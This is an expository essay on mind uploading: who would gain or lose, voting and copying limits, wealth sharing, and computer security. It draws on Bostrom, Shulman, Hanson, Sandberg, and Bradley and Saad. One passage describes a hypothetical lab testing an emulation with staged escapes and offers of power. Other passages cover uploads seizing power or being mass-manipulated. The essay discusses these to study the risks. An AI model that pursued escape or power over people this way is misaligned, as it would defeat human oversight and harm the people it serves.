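An upload inherits the motives of the person it was copied from, so uploading protects other people only if the upload cares about them or somebody can hold it to account. A thousand fast copies of one engineer might greatly reduce AGI's advantage over humans, but they could also widen the power gap between some humans and others. Without some rule that made them serve everyone, the copies would probably serve the engineer's friends and projects, or whoever owned their computers.

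Uploading would affect five groups very differently: the first people to upload, the few whose copies do most of the work, the owners of the computers, everyone who stays biological, and the uploads themselves.

### The first people to upload

The first uploads could live very long lives, at a speed no biological person could match. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) tentatively claim that someone could survive as an emulation much as a patient survives a coma. A person who rejects this view would gain little from a scan that destroyed her brain. If the scan left her alive, she would remain biological and depend on her upload's goodwill.

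An upload also needs computers to run on. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) points out that digital minds can use money to buy subjective time. At first, running twice as fast would cost about twice as much. At the $1,000 an hour calculated earlier for an upload that needs 10¹⁸ operations a second, a subjective year costs about $8.8 million at any speed. An upload running a thousand times faster would therefore spend about $8.8 billion in a calendar year. Hardly anyone could afford this, so the first uploads would probably run on computers owned by a laboratory or a government, which could switch them off.

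They would also have to stay ahead. *3. Uploading* says that uploading might work out well for someone who uploads early and then wins the race to improve herself, but predicts that it would go very badly for nearly everyone else, including most uploads. Early uploads could still lose the race, because later ones could start with better scans and faster chips. The screening described earlier favours people who don't want power, and they might refuse to race. They would then be at the mercy of any later upload who did want power, unless they had used their lead to set up rules that bound everyone.

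### The few whose copies do the work

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson expects most of the workforce to be copies of fewer than a thousand originals, or roughly one in eight million people alive today. In *Replication Ethics*, Kent (2019) gives technical reasons to expect few originals, since copying software should cost much less than scanning another brain, and engineers who make one emulation run more efficiently can use the improvement in every copy of it.

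Cheap copying would push the copies' wages down towards the cost of their computers, so the copies would not get rich. The person they were copied from might, if she could charge for the use of her mind. Suppose a copy's work is worth $10 an hour, and the next-best worker is 0.1 per cent less productive and willing to work for the cost of her hardware. Employers would pay about one cent an hour more for the copy. At that rate, a million copies working 2,000 hours a year would earn the original person $20 million a year, and a billion copies would earn her $20 billion.

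She would get this money only if the law gave her rights over her copies and she hadn't sold those rights before the scan. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that related copies might share rights in their intellectual property, so the income could also go to the copies as a group. They warn that one act of piracy could destroy that income. Stealing a copy would also amount to kidnapping, since the software is a person.

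The people employers copied most might not be the most talented. The economist Bryan Caplan argued that employers would prefer the most docile and "robot-like" humans, which Hanson disputes. Bostrom and Shulman worry that an unusually compliant person could copy herself into "an enormous exploited underclass", with each copy agreeing to the arrangement. She could therefore be extremely successful by number of copies even if most of them led poor, short lives. Bostrom and Shulman also expect economic pressure to erase "obsolete" minds often and give their hardware to newer ones. The original would also lose her income once employers found a better worker or a cheaper AGI.

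### The owners of the computers

If uploads spend nearly all their wages on computing, that money goes to whoever owns the computers. A firm with large data centres could make enormous profits while chips were scarce. But those profits would attract competitors, who would build more chips until some other input ran short. Shulman and Bostrom expect natural resources to become the limit eventually, in which case much of the gain would pass to the owners of energy, minerals and land.

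A government that owned the computers would gain power as well as money. It could staff its army and police with copies of loyal officers, so it would have less need to keep the public or even its own elite content. Bostrom and Shulman therefore want several groups in society to jointly supervise any autonomous security forces, so that nobody can use them for a coup.

Owners would have a great deal to lose from a break-in. Killing a biological population destroys most of what its economy can produce, but an attacker who replaced a population of uploads with his own could leave the hardware intact and take over its production. This makes attack more tempting. Copies of one person would also share her psychological weaknesses. Bostrom and Shulman point out that an attacker could experiment on one copy until he found a way to manipulate her, then use it on all the others. An employer who saved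 money by filling every job with copies of one person would expose the whole workforce to this attack.

### People who stay biological

Biological people would be safer if uploads kept AGI under control, and they could also benefit from the uploads' inventions. But they would struggle to earn a living, because an upload could do most jobs faster and eventually more cheaply. Hanson expects them to retire and live on their investments. In his scenario the economy doubles about every month, so $1,000 that kept pace with it would become about $4 million in a year. Caplan called this growth rate the "single craziest claim" in Hanson's book, and Hanson defended it. Even if the economy doubled only once a year, $100,000 that kept pace would become $3.2 million in five years.

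This helps only people who own something when the growth begins and can keep it afterwards. Hanson thinks the shared legal system described earlier could let them keep it. He was writing about AGI, but the argument may be stronger for uploads, because they would own property under the same laws and the first of them would have biological friends and relatives.

Sotala and Yampolskiy reply that people with negligible power have no assurance that anyone will keep them around. They use the earlier example of Britain's working horses, whose numbers fell once their work no longer paid for their feed. The horses owned nothing, so the comparison best fits biological people without savings. Shareholders would be better off, but only while courts and police enforced their claims, and uploads would increasingly staff both. Sotala and Yampolskiy add that humans clear forests to build homes even when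 other species live there. Uploads who wanted land for data centres might come to see cities the same way.

Uploads that ran much faster than biological people would make those people's property less secure. Bostrom and Shulman observe that if wars, revolutions and seizures of property kept happening at their usual intervals, but on digital timescales, a biological person would have to live through an implausibly large number of them. If a society normally had one such upheaval every 200 years, and uploads made everything happen a thousand times faster, there would be one about every ten weeks, or 250 in a 50-year retirement. Even if biological people had only a 1 per cent chance of losing their property in each upheaval, their chance of still having it at the end of the retirement would be about 8 per cent.

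Politics might not speed up that much, since armies would still have to move and power stations would still have to be built. Copies of loyal minds could enforce a constitution indefinitely, but this would protect biological people only if the constitution included protections for them.

Biological people could also lose their wealth legally. Sotala and Yampolskiy give the examples of selling them addictive substances and spreading values that shift power away from them. They report Moravec's view that governments could tax machines to support human populations for a long time. They also report Sandberg's view that legal and economic controls would be risky on their own but useful alongside other protections. A tax on uploads would have the same weakness as property rights, because biological people would need enough political power to keep it.

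### The uploads themselves

An upload would not age or catch diseases, and a virtual house costs much less than a real one. Shulman and Bostrom expect the cost of a good life for a humanlike digital mind to fall far below the cost for a biological person. For that to happen, computing must become much cheaper. Even an upload who needed only 10¹⁵ operations a second would draw about a kilowatt on the figures used earlier, roughly ten times as much as a human body.

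An uploaded person's welfare would depend on whoever ran her computer. Somebody could create, imprison, copy and kill people inside a private machine without anyone outside noticing, so Bostrom and Shulman think uploads may need something like child protection services.

Ethical questions would arise long before the first human upload. According to Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, Sandberg started thinking about them one evening when he switched off his office computer and realised that he was deleting a neural network. He decided that the network was simpler than the metabolism of the bacteria he stepped on, but that a complex enough one might be worth caring about. Scientists will probably emulate animals before people. In *Ethics of brain emulations* (2014), Sandberg regards the moral status of emulated animals as uncertain and proposes judging their treatment by analogy with real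 animals. In a 2015 talk, *How much should we care for virtual mice?*, he argued that an experiment too painful for a biological mouse may also be too painful for its emulation. He favours caution because nobody can know whether it is.

Virtual mice might eventually spare real ones, but Gizmodo reports a warning that researchers will probably have to experiment on real animals to make the virtual ones accurate. Anyone who cares about animal suffering should therefore count these experiments among the harms of uploading, even if the programme never produces a human upload.

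In *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) argue that the measures that make a digital mind safe for others may seriously wrong that mind. They imagine a company that builds an emulation called Emma in 2080, after disasters have led governments to ban more advanced AI of other kinds. The company combines brain scans from thousands of volunteers. The result is incoherent until, after the equivalent of several million years of processing, Emma reaches a state resembling dreams or psychosis. She needs about another million before she can think clearly.

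The company then tests her by tricking her into believing she has escaped, offering her chances to copy herself or kill her enemies, and watching what she does. When she chooses badly, engineers erase her memory, adjust her mind and test her again. They make her feel fear or stress when she has unwanted thoughts, until she stops having them. They also put her through betrayal and bereavement to see whether her goals survive. This stage takes about ten million subjective years, and group tests of her copies take another ten billion. The company sells her widely only after these tests.

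Bradley and Saad list ten ways in which this treatment plausibly wrongs Emma. The company creates her for its own purposes, makes her suffer and destroys many of her copies. It deceives and brainwashes her, watches her constantly, confines her and limits her abilities. It also makes her work without fair pay or free consent, and gives her no say in the rules she lives under. They see a strong presumption against creating such a mind until somebody has shown how to make it safe ethically, but they don't claim that developers could never do so.

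Emma is a composite, not an upload of any particular person. An upload of the engineer would avoid some of Emma's treatment. She would start with a working mind and values of her own, so the laboratory would not have to spend millions of subjective years giving her any. The engineer could also consent before the scan.

Consent would not solve everything, because a test of how a copy of the engineer would use power works only if she believes the power is real. She could agree in advance to some deception, as patients in a drug trial agree not to know whether they are taking the drug. But patients can leave a trial, and a laboratory could hardly let her leave while it was testing whether she would try to escape. Restoring her from her first-day copy raises a similar problem, because although it would keep her values stable, it might end the life of the person she had become.

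A developer that harms an upload may not be able to make up for it by giving the upload a good life afterwards. Bradley and Saad quote the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, who observes that supporting a colleague's pay rise does not entitle him to punch her in the nose. Kindness to one copy also would not make up for the suffering of another that the developer had already deleted. Bostrom and Shulman suggest saving early AIs and compensating them once the danger has passed, which would at least compensate a continuation of the mind that suffered. Bradley and Saad ask what would stop someone from eventually destroying the backups.

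The developer's other reply is that mistreating a few uploads is better than letting a more careless rival, or an unsafe AGI, take over. Bradley and Saad distrust this reasoning because people have often used it to excuse atrocities, and because a race gets worse when every company reasons this way. Their objection is a good answer to a company protecting its market share, but it is weaker if there is strong independent evidence that AGI will otherwise kill everyone, since most people accept some harm to a few to prevent a much greater disaster. Even then, the developer would have to show that the tests were necessary and as mild as possible.

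Doubts about whether emulations are conscious don't remove the problem. Bradley and Saad think it would be unreasonable, on present evidence, to give less than a 1 per cent chance that Emma's interests matter as much as a human's. At 1 per cent, ten billion subjective years of testing would carry the same expected harm as 100 million years of testing on someone who certainly mattered.

### Votes when people can copy themselves

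If uploads are people and each gets a vote to protect its interests, anyone who can afford enough computers could win an election by copying herself. If an upload costs $1 an hour to run, as in the cheapest case considered earlier, ten million extra voters would cost $10 million for the hour it took to vote. Bostrom and Shulman conclude that a society able to mass-produce minds that reliably support a cause must either change "one person, one vote" or regulate the creation of such minds.

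*3. Uploading* proposes giving each original person one vote, however many copies she has. While she is alive, she shares the vote with her copies. After she dies, her upload inherits it, or several copies divide it between them. Shulman and Bostrom also suggest that people who copy themselves might have to share their voting power with the copies.

The table compares the two rules in a world of eight billion biological people, where all the uploads are copies of 1,000 originals who died when they were scanned.

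| Number of uploads | Uploads' share of the vote if each upload has one vote | Uploads' share if each original has one vote |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.01 per cent | 0.00001 per cent |
| 8 billion | 50 per cent | 0.00001 per cent |
| 80 billion | 91 per cent | 0.00001 per cent |

The first rule would eventually let uploads decide who owns everything, including biological people's savings. The second rule removes the incentive to make copies for their votes, but it would leave 80 billion people almost powerless, which is one of the wrongs on Bradley and Saad's list. The second rule is easiest to defend for a copy made an hour ago, who still agrees with her original about nearly everything. After living separately for a subjective century, the copy would have her own interests and almost no voting power to protect them.

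One compromise would be to let each copy earn a full vote after a waiting period, as children do. For an upload running a thousand times faster than a biological person, a wait of 18 calendar years would last 18,000 subjective years, while a wait of 18 subjective years would end in less than a calendar week. No single waiting period would seem fair to both uploads and biological people, so the rule would probably work only if the number of copies were also limited.

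### Limits on copying

Shulman and Bostrom defend limits on copying by imagining that people could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine. Most societies would soon restrict this, because otherwise a few people could bankrupt the welfare system. A government could issue a fixed number of permits, or require anyone making a copy to deposit enough money to support it. At $1 an hour, 50 subjective years of computing would require a deposit of about $440,000. A deposit that large would stop someone from making ten million voters for an afternoon, but it would also let rich people have far more copies than poor people.

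These rules would have to apply inside private computers. Bostrom and Shulman accept that society would need to monitor any hardware able to run a mind. They suggest using digital inspectors who forget each visit, like the treaty inspectors described earlier. They also think the law might give illegally made copies less political power, so that nobody would gain by making them. This would probably deter criminals, but it would punish the copies for what their maker did.

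Rules that treat uploads differently need a better justification than that uploads run on computers. Shulman and Bostrom adopt the principle that two beings with the same functions and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, whatever they are made of and however they came into existence. They accept that people may have different duties to minds very unlike their own, but say that this does not apply to brain emulations. A useful test is whether biological people would accept the same rule if they could copy themselves. Limits on copying pass this test fairly easily, but a law that reserved all property for biological people would fail it.

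### Sharing the wealth

A basic income is often proposed to support people who lose their jobs to AI. Shulman and Bostrom point out that a fast-growing population of digital minds could exhaust it. A fund of $80 trillion a year would give eight billion biological people $10,000 each. If 72 billion uploads had an equal claim, each person and upload would get $1,000, too little for a biological person to live on in most rich countries. Distributing the money according to how much each recipient would benefit would be even worse for biological people if uploads became cheap to run. The same amount could then give an upload a year of life or a biological person a day.

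Shulman and Bostrom offer a compromise for sharing resources with "super-beneficiaries", digital minds that get far more well-being than humans from the same resources. Giving these minds 99.99 per cent of all resources and humans 0.01 per cent would be almost ideal for someone who wanted the greatest total well-being. It might also be at least 90 per cent as good for humans as having everything, because digital minds could make the world enormously richer. If the economy grew a millionfold, 0.01 per cent of it would be a hundred times the size of today's economy. With only tenfold growth, humans would have to live on a thousandth of what they have now, so the compromise is attractive only if growth is immense.

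The agreement would also have to last after humans had become a tiny minority. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of contented digital minds who want to uphold it, though they ask whether it is right to design people so that they will consent. Uploads inherit their originals' motives, so a society of uploads would instead have to choose originals who keep promises, and then stop selection among copies from favouring copies who break them.

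An ordinary upload may not be a super-beneficiary. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'* objects that the original paper conflates a single mind with a stronger claim than any human and a large population whose claims add up to more. An upload running at normal speed would have about the same claim as a biological person, so uploads would outweigh biological people mainly by outnumbering them. Limits on copying therefore matter more than any theory of superhuman well-being.

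How we count copies also matters. Kent asks whether living exactly the same life N times, in sealed simulations with no outside influences, is worth N times as much as living it once, or only about as much. Bostrom and Shulman hold that running the same program twice produces twice as much conscious experience, other things being equal. Copies who do different jobs and meet different people would soon diverge, so even someone who counted identical lives only once would have to count most working uploads separately.

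*Propositions* goes further on sharing. It suggests that in a good outcome everyone should have access to at least a "fantastically good life", and that existing humans might control about 10 per cent of all accessible resources, spread broadly among them. *Comment on "Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society"* finds the list too conservative and too anthropomorphic, as if it were adapting the Universal Declaration of Human Rights to a world where the declaration's basic categories no longer apply. This is a fair worry about any rule that gives something to each person, since an upload might split into a thousand copies for an hour. It matters less for a fund reserved for people alive before uploading began, because their number would be fixed.

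### Letting everyone upload

Another way to close the gap is to let everyone upload, but this would be very expensive at first. Even if a scan cost $100,000, scanning eight billion people would cost $800 trillion, about seven times what the world economy produces in a year. Running them all at normal speed would then take 8,000 of the one-gigawatt data centres described earlier if each upload needed 10¹⁵ operations a second, or eight million if each needed 10¹⁸. Wide access would have to wait until emulation became cheap, and by then the first uploads might have had thousands of subjective years to make the rules.

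Equal access to scanning would not give people equal power, because richer uploads could buy more speed and more copies. *3. Uploading* proposes forbidding most of these advantages, or requiring uploads who use them to accept drawbacks such as a loss of mental privacy or close supervision by an aligned AI. But uploads need speed and copies to keep up with AGI, so limits that made them less dangerous to other people would also make them less able to protect people from AGI. One answer would be to exempt a small trusted research team while it worked on AGI safety. The team would protect everyone else but also have power over them, so people would need some way to take that power back when the work was finished.

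### Open development and computer security

Publishing the technology might prevent one company or government from monopolising it. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) argue in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* that openness makes emulation safer if people can secure the computers that run uploads, but may make it more dangerous if computers are deeply and unavoidably insecure. They tentatively favour open science and free software, pointing to some arguments that security may be achievable.

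Security matters so much because people could gain power by stealing computing time. If owners can enforce their rights to their processors, someone who wants an army of uploads has to buy or rent the machines, which costs money and attracts attention. If processors are easy to steal, that person can take other people's and run copies of himself on them. Eckersley and Sandberg expect emulation to be comparatively safe if processors are secure, and more likely to destabilise relations between states if they are not.

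Under open development, a project could release the software that runs emulations so that outsiders could look for flaws, while each upload kept her own brain scan private. However, many computers running the same software would share any undiscovered flaw, and Bostrom and Shulman warn that one attack might then succeed against all of them. Nobody can recall software after publishing it, so a project unsure about security would do better to wait.

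Waiting also has drawbacks. Eckersley and Sandberg think emulation would generally be safer if it came sooner, because slower processors would make its effects more gradual. They also suggest, with less confidence, that it may be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them, because there would then be more uploads at the start. This could spread power among more originals, but only if the project had scanned many different people instead of copying a few.
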